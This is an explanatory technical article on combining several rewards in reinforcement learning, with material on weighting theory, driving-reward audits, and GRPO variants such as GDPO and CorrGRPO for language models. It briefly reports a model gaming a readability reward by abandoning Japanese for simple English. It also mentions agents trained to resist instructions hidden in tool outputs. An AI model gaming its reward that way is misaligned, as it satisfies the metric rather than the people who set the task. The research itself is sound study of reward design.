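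Quality divided by time is a weighted product with powers of 1 and −1. The designer still has to choose the powers, which determine how a percentage change in one score trades against a percentage change in the other. If the designer gave quality a power above about 6.2, answer A would win in any unit.

Division also requires a quality score with a meaningful zero. Suppose the designer measures quality from 5.8, the lowest acceptable score. Answer A then gets 2.2/3 = 0.73 and answer B gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the order reverses. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so dividing them by time or cost gives an arbitrary ranking.

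### Scores with arbitrary zeros, negative values or only an order

If scores can be negative, having a meaningful zero for each score isn't enough to justify adding them. Weymark and Tsui proved that when the scores' units can be changed separately, the only continuous ranking that stays the same under those changes is a ranking by one score alone. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter proof.

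Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and a neutral answer scores 0 for both. Changing the units could turn the first answer's scores into 0.001 and −1,000, or into 1,000 and −0.001, while the neutral answer's stay at 0. The ranking must therefore place all helpful but unsafe answers above the neutral answer, or all of them below it. Nebel shows that safe but unhelpful answers must then fall on the opposite side, so the sign of one score determines how any answer compares with the neutral one. The rest of the proof extends this to comparisons between any two answers.

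Scores that are only ordinal, or that each have an arbitrary zero and unit, allow even more changes, so the same conclusion holds for them. Even one such score can make an index meaningless. Welsch points out that some water-quality indexes combine temperature, which has an arbitrary zero, with amounts of pollutants, which have a true zero. The only meaningful rankings of this kind use temperature alone or pollution alone.

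Adding ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on which other options are in the comparison, as it did in ordinal reinforcement learning. In another of Welsch's examples, three pollutants have levels of 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. From the first year to the second, two of the three levels rise, so adding the ranks indicates more pollution. The same happens from the second year to the third. But comparing the first year directly with the third indicates less pollution, because two of the three levels fall. If all three years are ranked together, they tie.

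Munda and Nardo still recommend related voting rules for people who want weights to express importance. These rules need only the order of the options on each score, but they ignore how large the differences are.

### What a product costs

A product is zero if any of its factors is zero. If a designer multiplies quality by a formatting score, an excellent answer with a formatting score of 0 gets the same reward as a useless one. A model that rarely gets the formatting right then learns almost nothing about quality. Adding a small constant to each factor avoids the zeros but makes the ranking depend on the unit again, since adding 0.01 to a time in minutes is a bigger change than adding 0.01 to the same time in seconds.

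When scores are multiplied, a change in one of them also counts as a percentage of its current value. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines indicators of life expectancy, schooling and income, each between 0 and 1. The index was their arithmetic mean until 2010 and has been their geometric mean since (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). Suppose two countries both raise their life-expectancy indicator from 0.60 to 0.63. Under the old formula, this would offset a loss of 0.03 on the income indicator in either country. Under the new one, it would offset a 4.8% loss, which is 0.038 where the income indicator is 0.8 but only 0.010 where it is 0.2.

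Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the index's new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and expected most users not to notice. The formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. Multiplying scores implies exchange rates between them, as adding does, but the rates are harder to see because they vary from case to case.

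When an optimizer averages the combined score, the theorems leave open whether to average the product or its logarithm. Both rank single outcomes identically, and a change of unit doesn't change how policies rank by either average. But the logarithm is concave, so averaging it favours more reliable policies than averaging the product does.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a model can respond to a sensitive question in three ways. It can give full details (option 1), give a cautious partial answer (option 2) or refuse (option 3).

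```
Safety
 9 |  3
 8 |     .
 7 |        .
 6 |           .
 5 |              .
 4 |           2     .
 3 |                    .
 2 |                       .
 1 |                          1
   +-----------------------------
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9   Helpfulness
```

All three options are *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other option is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 1 + 8w for option 1, 4 for option 2 and 9 − 8w for option 3. For any w, option 1 or option 3 has a sum of at least 5, so no weights select option 2. In the diagram, option 2 lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can't select a point below a line between two other options.

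Multiplying the scores does select option 2, whose product is 16, compared with 9 for each of the others. *Tchebycheff scalarization* also selects it. This method measures how far each score falls short of the best available value, then selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 points for option 2 and 8 for each of the others.

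This limit of weighted sums disappears if the policy may randomize and only averages matter. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Tossing a coin to choose between options 1 and 3 gives an average of 5 on both scores, which beats option 2. But a weighted sum still can't single out this even mix, because equal weights make every mix of options 1 and 3 tie, and any other weights favor one of the two options alone. Tchebycheff scalarization can single out each mix with a suitable choice of weights.

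An average safety score of 5 may not be good enough if half the answers are dangerous and the other half are refusals. A designer who cares about each answer should combine the scores before averaging. If the scores are multiplied for each answer and then averaged, the coin toss gets 9 and option 2 gets 16. If they are averaged first and then multiplied, the coin toss gets 25 and option 2 still gets 16. A weighted sum is convenient because it gives the same result in either order.

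Combining averages nonlinearly makes training harder because the optimizer has only noisy estimates of them. For instance, the square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. Earlier methods needed many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning to cope with this bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method for concave combinations that comes within ε of the best policy with a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

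Experiments confirm that weighted sums miss some solutions, but the alternatives often perform poorly too. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner using weighted sums missed solutions in the dents even after trying 11 sets of weights. The Tchebycheff version also found few solutions and lost some of them later in training. A method that keeps a whole set of Pareto-optimal solutions during training found most of them. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, found a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization more robust than weighted sums, but it had trouble where the available trade-offs had gaps as well as dents. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear combinations in PPO and reports that they failed in practice despite their theoretical promise. In one case, the returns were so noisy that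 PPO's usual safeguard against large updates could not control them.

### Absolute priority

Some designers want safety to take priority over any gain in helpfulness. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus W times the probability of a catastrophe. With W at a million, a 2-point gain in helpfulness still outweighs an added one-in-a-million risk. Raising W shrinks the risk that a given gain can outweigh, but never to zero.

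*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states absolute priority as an axiom called Safety First, under which any gamble with some chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than every safe option. This contradicts continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also relies on to derive a single reward. Suppose a good answer is better than a mediocre one, and both are safe. Continuity requires some probability α for which a gamble that gives the good answer with probability α and a catastrophe otherwise is as good as the mediocre answer. But the gamble is worse than the mediocre answer for every α below 1 and better at α = 1, so no such α exists.

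In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that even without continuity, preferences that meet the other three conditions can be represented by a list of numbers compared in order. The option with the higher first number wins, and the second number matters only if the first numbers tie. This ranking, called *lexicographic*, stays the same if the designer changes each number's unit and zero separately, or adds any multiple of the first number to the second. The theorems that left only the ranking by one score all assumed continuity, and without that assumption a second score can at least break ties.

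*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives algorithms that maximize a first reward and then, among the policies that do so, a second. In a fixed task with finitely many states and actions, a weighted sum with a large enough weight W on the first reward would also select one of these policies, but how large W must be depends on the task. In practice, policies' estimated returns on the first reward almost never tie exactly, so the second reward would rarely affect which policy is chosen. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that addresses this by allowing some slack on each objective.

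Another common approach is to maximize one score subject to a limit on another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that this can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose average safety must be at least 0. Policy A has helpfulness 1 and safety 0, while policy B has helpfulness 5 and safety −1. A is preferred because B breaks the limit. If each policy is mixed half and half with a third that has helpfulness 0 and safety 2, both mixtures are within the limit. The mixture with B is more helpful (2.5 against 0.5), so the preference reverses. Maximizing the average of a single reward cannot reproduce both choices.

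### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the rewards closely. For nine of these, they could estimate the return from three kinds of trip: reaching the destination, crashing halfway there and staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

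One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, as much as the car earned by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Knox and colleagues calculated a return of 501 for crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Almost all of the difference between crashing and arriving came from the progress the car missed after the crash.

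Another reward subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but ten times a second it added the car's speed in kilometres per hour as points. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car regained the lost points in a sixth of a second.

For the two remaining rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One reward, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. The returns were 0.8 for success, −10.1 for crashing halfway and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Driving therefore beats waiting if the probability of success is above

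(−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83.

A car that crashes on one crossing in seven would pass this test. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is one crash per 0.11 kilometres. For the other reward, it is one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Even under that reward, the strictest of the nine, a car would pass if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but more realistic assumptions would be unlikely to close a gap that large.

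The weights mostly came from trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. A small collision penalty can help early in training, because with a large one the car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining conflicting objectives among the main challenges of designing driving rewards.

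### When a sum is the right choice

Adding scores of different kinds can be legitimate, even though the audit shows that the weights were wrong. Every driver accepts some risk of a crash to get somewhere. Knox and colleagues point out that if each score measures something the designer really wants, and the weights are correct, an optimizer that gives up some of one score for more of another is doing what it should. A correctly weighted penalty for fuel use would hardly affect the number of collisions, because the penalty for a collision would be so much larger.

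Sometimes a physical fact sets the exchange rate between two scores, as when phosphorus and nitrogen are weighted by the damage each does. Money can also serve as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so an added one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. At that rate, a route that adds this risk to save $5 of fuel isn't worth taking.

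When no such figure exists, Munda and Nardo recommend asking for trade-offs directly. The designer compares two options that differ in only two scores and adjusts one score until the options are equally good. For n scores, n − 1 such comparisons determine the weights, apart from their overall size. Suppose the designer of the first example decides that a quality of 8 after 3 seconds is as good as a quality of 7 after 1 second. Each second then lowers the total by 0.5 points, and each minute lowers it by 30. In either unit, answer A gets 6.5 and answer B gets 5.75, so the ranking no longer depends on the unit.

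The designer should also check that the exchange rate between the scores is constant. If an extra second of waiting matters less after a minute than at the start, the designer should apply a nonlinear function to the time score before adding it to the others.

Even a score in the right unit may measure the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of a route that a car completes. One policy always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and doesn't start the rest. Both average the same progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway. Changing the weight on progress can't make one policy score higher than the other, so the designer has to score arrival itself.

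## What happens when language models are trained on several rewards at once?

A language model learning to solve math problems might get one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format and a third for keeping the answer short. Engineers usually give GRPO a weighted sum of these rewards. The weights set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also affects how much each reward counts. Several recent methods differ mainly in what they divide by.

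### Adding first or normalizing first

Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. Dividing by the number of answers gives −1 and 1.)

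Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, object that earning two rewards should produce a stronger signal than earning one. Their method normalizes each reward before adding:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives an advantage Aₖ for each answer.
2. Add these up with the designer's weights: A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ and so on.
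3. Divide every A by the standard deviation of A over the whole batch of prompts.

(The third step also subtracts the batch average, which is always 0 because the advantages in each group add up to 0.) Before the third step, the two cases above now give ±0.71 and ±1.41.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. The tool-calling rewards were a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The mathematics rewards were each 0 or 1, one for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The coding runs below gave one reward for the share of tests passed and another, only when the program passed every test, for staying within the same token limit.

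| Test and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other goal, GRPO | Other goal, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% well formatted | 80.7% well formatted |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% well formatted | 82.2% well formatted |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% too long |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% too long |
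| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% too long | 14.3% too long |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. Both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, where the untrained 7B model had scored 55.4% but exceeded the length limit 86% of the time. When the coding task included a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

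Other researchers have found smaller differences between GDPO and GRPO. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GDPO scored 45.0 overall and GRPO scored 41.4, but the scores were 63.3 and 63.2 on one Qwen2.5 model and 68.0 and 68.7 on another. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GDPO, because their formula for it ends by dividing by each group's standard deviation instead of the batch's, which would make ±0.71 and ±1.41 equal again.

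### Is GDPO's argument right?

In the example with totals of 0 and 2, GRPO ignores how far apart the scores in a group are, as it also does with a single reward. Subtracting the average without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does, would fix this, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages than either alternative.

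More distinct advantages aren't necessarily more accurate. In *BalCapRL*, which applies GDPO to image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that, given the other answers in the group, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on the total of its rewards. They regard this as a loss of information. But a designer who adds two rewards with equal weights has decided that an answer with rewards of 1 and 0 is as good as one with 0 and 1, so an optimizer that treats them differently isn't following the designer's weights.

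One of the examples in *GDPO* doesn't work as described. Three answers score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. With equal weights, though, the normalized rewards are 0.577, 0.577, −1.155 and −0.577, −0.577, 1.155, which cancel exactly. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer. The second reward is then a constant minus the first, so its normalized values are the same size with opposite signs.

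Separate normalization does make a difference when the totals in a group vary. Suppose answer A is right but badly formatted, and answer B is wrong but well formatted. Both have a total of 1. Their advantages depend on the other two answers in the group:

| Other two answers | GRPO: A | GRPO: B | Separate normalization: A | Separate normalization: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, one of them well formatted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
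| Both well formatted, one of them right | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.37 |

In the first group, right answers are rarer than well-formatted ones, so correctness counts for more than formatting and A ranks above B. In the second group, bad formatting is rarer than wrong answers, so it is penalized more and B ranks above A.

### Exchange rates that drift during training

Before its last step, GDPO's update is the sum of the updates that GRPO would make for each reward alone. In a large group, GRPO gives a pass/fail reward with success rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the exchange rate between two such rewards depends on both success rates:

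| Answers that are right | Answers that are well formatted | Format failures that one right answer makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2 |

In the last row, a format failure is penalized five times as heavily as a wrong answer, although the designer gave both rewards a weight of 1. The effect is weaker in small groups, because most of them contain no format failure. With groups of eight, the last figure averages about 0.7.

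Success rates usually change at different speeds. On the tool-calling task above, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly under GRPO while the format reward was still changing. Liang and colleagues make the related criticism that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting".

The drift may explain part of GDPO's success. In the mathematics runs, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps. After that, GDPO would have heavily penalized the few remaining overlong answers, which fits its lower rate of overlong answers in every comparison. The drift doesn't explain GDPO's higher accuracy. A poor choice of weights for GRPO apparently doesn't explain it either, since Liu and colleagues also tried several smaller weights on length and GDPO still had the better trade-off.

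*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that uses the first two steps of GDPO without the third. It supports separate normalization by proving that the method ranks the answers in a group in the same order even if someone changes the unit and zero of each reward separately. The method has no fixed ranking, since the order of two answers can depend on which others are in the group, as the example of A and B showed. The result is therefore consistent with the previous section's theorems, which show that the only continuous fixed ranking unaffected by such changes is a ranking by one score alone.

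Ichihara and colleagues also show that GRPO's advantage correlates more strongly with rewards that have larger standard deviations. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. With MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. With GRPO, which adds the rewards directly, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. GPT-4o-mini rated its translations above the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for MO-GRPO. Adding the rewards directly gave them a relative weighting that nobody had chosen. MO-GRPO's weighting,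 which equalizes the spreads of the rewards, was a better guess.

A second experiment gave a simple learner 50 actions and three measurements of how good each action was, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. Dividing each measurement by its spread makes sense here because the spread is mostly noise, and noisier measurements should get less weight. This reason doesn't apply when the spread reflects real differences between answers.

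### Dividing by correlations

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus twice the covariance of each pair, so GRPO's advantages shrink when rewards rise and fall together and grow when one reward rises as another falls.

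*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how dividing summed rewards by their standard deviation can turn noise into large advantages. This happens when one reward falls about as much as another rises, because the totals are then nearly equal and their standard deviation is tiny.

Hu and colleagues focus on a different problem, which is that rewards with large scales dominate the sum of covariances. In their example, two small rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and a third, larger one is almost unrelated to either. The third reward's variance accounts for 14.17 of the total 15.55, or 91%, so the correlation between the first two hardly affects the result.

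CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. It divides the centered total by

√(sum of all correlations between the rewards) + ε,

where each reward's correlation with itself counts as 1, a reward that doesn't vary within the group counts as 0, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the correlations add up to 5.39, so CorrGRPO divides by 2.32 where GRPO divides by 3.94, and its advantages are 1.7 times as large. All the answers in a group share the same divisor, so CorrGRPO keeps the designer's exchange rates within each group and changes only how much each group counts.

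On four coding benchmarks, CorrGRPO had the highest average score for every size of model tested:

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

Hu and colleagues also trained agents with one reward for completing a user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded between 5.5% and 8.0% of the time after CorrGRPO and between 8.8% and 13.9% of the time after GRPO.

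It's unclear how much of this is due to the correlations. CorrGRPO is the same as Dr. GRPO when there is only one reward, because it then divides by 1. With several rewards, it still passes on the size of the gaps between totals, which GRPO discards. The main experiments don't include a comparison with Dr. GRPO, which would separate the effect of keeping the gap sizes from the effect of the correlations.

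The formula can also fail badly when rewards with different weights conflict. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and short answers earn 0.5, and a group has four correct long answers and four wrong short ones. The totals are 1 and 0.5, so the centered totals are ±0.25. The correlation between the two rewards is −1, so the correlations add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and CorrGRPO divides ±0.25 by ε alone. If ε were one millionth, the advantages would be ±250,000, compared with ±1 under GRPO. Clipping the gradient would limit the size of the step, but this one group would determine its direction. The problem may not have come up in the experiments. Most of the coding and tool-calling rewards tend to rise together, and the two agent rewards had equal weights, so their centered totals would also be zero if they conflicted completely.

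### Small side rewards that take over

Designers often add a small penalty for length or for each use of a tool, mainly as a tie-breaker. Under GRPO, this penalty can have a larger effect than a wrong answer. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, train agents that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in on parts of them. They consider a group of N correct answers, one of which receives an extra penalty of ε, for instance for one more zoom.

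That answer's reward is ε(N − 1)/N below the group's average, and each of the others is ε/N above it. The standard deviation is ε√(N − 1)/N. When GRPO divides, ε cancels, and the advantage of the costly answer is

−√(N − 1),

which is −3.32 for a group of 12. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. As with the bonus for diverse answers described earlier, making the cost smaller doesn't help.

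Groups in which every answer is correct become common as the model improves. If it answers correctly 90% of the time, 28% of groups of 12 are all correct, and at 99% the figure is 89%. The same thing happens when every answer is wrong. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, 28% of groups contain no correct answer, and a penalty for tool use then favors the attempts in which the model gave up soonest.

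Lin and colleagues avoid this by dividing all advantages in a batch by the same number, which preserves the ratio between any two of them. The table compares several methods on a group of 12, with a penalty of 0.01.

| Method | Correct answer with the extra cost, all others correct | Wrong answer, half the group correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −3.32 | −1 |
| GDPO, both weights 1 | −3.32 | −1 |
| GDPO, weight of 0.01 on the cost | −0.033 | −1 |
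| Dr. GRPO | −0.009 | −0.5 |
| CorrGRPO | −0.009 | −0.5 |
| ViRA | −0.010 | −0.55 |

The figures for GDPO and ViRA are before the division by a number common to the batch. GDPO with equal weights is worse than GRPO in one respect, because it inflates the cost in every group where the cost varies, while GRPO does so only where the answers are all right or all wrong. But GDPO applies the designer's weights after normalizing, so a small weight stays small, whereas GRPO applies the weight before dividing, so it cancels in those groups.

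This inflation sometimes helps. When Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without the division in the tool-calling experiment, none of the resulting model's answers had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness score has a range of 6 and the format score a range of 1. With the division, differences in format produce a full-sized advantage whenever the correctness scores tie, but without it they have little influence in any group.

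### Giving one reward priority

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes the easier reward whatever its weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for correctness and brevity, and tried to prioritize correctness by keeping its weight at 1 while lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers on AIME moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

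They then paid the length reward only for correct answers:

| Answer | Plain length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

To see why this makes such a difference, suppose the model solves a problem with probability L if it reasons at length and S if it keeps within the limit. With the plain reward, long reasoning earns a higher average reward if L is greater than S + w. This is impossible with w = 1, and with w = 0.5 long reasoning must raise the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems meet that condition, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 changes little. With the conditional reward, long reasoning is better if L is greater than (1 + w)S. Even with w = 1, this holds whenever long reasoning more than doubles the success rate, which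 is common on hard problems.

GRPO and GDPO don't exactly maximize the average reward, but the results fit this pattern. With the conditional reward and w = 1, overlong answers became much more common on the hard AIME problems than on the easier MATH ones.

| 7B model, w = 1 | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | MATH accuracy | MATH too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
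| GRPO, plain | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, plain | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

Lowering the weight on the conditional reward also worked as intended, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily.

A model trained with a conditional reward can still learn to sacrifice the more important reward for the less important one, although Liu and colleagues write that such a reward forces the model to maximize the more important one first. If long reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and short reasoning 35%, short reasoning has the higher average reward with w = 1, at 0.70 against 0.60, so the model would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy to be brief.

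Conversely, an easy check can decide whether a more important reward counts. Ye and colleagues reward image captions for precision, coverage and good writing. Rewarding coverage encourages captions that are too long, and rewarding precision encourages ones that are too short, so they give the writing reward only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. They decided against a penalty that grows with the difference in length, because it would pull captions towards the reference length before the model had explored alternatives.

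A plain sum can also guarantee priority for single answers if the more important reward outweighs everything that could count against it. The coding reward in *CorrGRPO* has this property. It gives up to 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and compiling, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing all tests and up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution. A bonus of up to 0.20 for speed goes only to programs that pass. A program that passes every test therefore gets at least 0.95, and one that fails any test gets at most 0.70. GDPO wouldn't preserve this guarantee, because it divides each reward by its own spread.

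Liang and colleagues propose postponing the choice of priorities until after training. They train one policy for each reward and another that represents failure on any of them, all within one network. When the model writes an answer, it combines the policies' predictions for each word using weights. The designer still has to choose these weights, but can change them at any time without retraining the model. This method did better than GRPO and GDPO on all three models in the science experiment, with overall scores of 62.7, 71.3 and 69.3.

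### Rewarding answers that are good on every count

In some cases, a designer wants an answer to be acceptable in every respect and doesn't want excellence in one to make up for failure in another. Wang and colleagues extend their log-sigmoid transformation to this goal. To count as good, an answer now has to beat a separate reference answer on each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The combined reward is

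u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on one property, so the sum is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgments are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good on every property. Their Theorem 2 states that KL-penalized training with this reward and β = 1 makes the model behave like the reference policy restricted to answers that are good on every property. Like the single-reward theorem, it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

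Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw Bradley–Terry leads over the references are 2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60, which both add up to 4.39. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. With the transformed rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced answer by

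(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.45 × 0.99) = 1.8.

The independence assumption concerns judgments of one particular answer. It allows helpful answers to be less harmless in general, but it fails if, for example, the judges who find a given answer helpful are also more likely to find it harmless. Dependence hardly matters for the two answers compared here. The probability of being good on both counts must lie between 0.80 and 0.90 for the first answer and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second, so the true factor is between 1.8 and 2.0. Dependence can matter a great deal when judgments are less decisive. If an answer has a 50% chance of having each property, its chance of having both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

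The transformed sum still has exchange rates, but they depend on the quality of the answer. Raising a property's score slightly adds reward in proportion to the probability that the answer is *not* good on that property. For the unbalanced answer above, a small increase in helpfulness adds 0.55/0.01 = 55 times as much reward as the same increase in harmlessness. Unlike GDPO's exchange rates, these don't depend on which other answers are in the group. The designer can still adjust them by choosing different reference answers. A lower reference for one property makes that property easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other.

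To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and counted an answer as a success if it beat the untrained model's median score on both. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum did better in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. It also did better when the model had moved only slightly from where it started, and so had little opportunity for reward hacking. This suggests part of the gain comes from how the rewards combine, not only from flattening very high scores.

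### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Some rewards are safe to add only with the right formula and weight. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) wanted models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1 that matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. Rewarding only correctness encourages confident guessing. If only accurate confidence is rewarded, a model can score perfectly by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

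They add the two. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The second term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the extreme cases. A right answer with full confidence gets 1, and a wrong answer with no confidence gets 0. By the same formula, a wrong answer with full confidence gets −1.

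If an answer is right with probability p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

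A weight of 1 on correctness is the smallest that always gives a higher best average reward to an answer that is more likely to be right. With a weight λ, the best average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is λp − p(1 − p). Its slope at p = 0 is λ − 1, which is negative when λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

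Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, breaks the guarantee. The reward becomes 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating q = p still maximizes the average reward, which is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Best average, Brier | Best average, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
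| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

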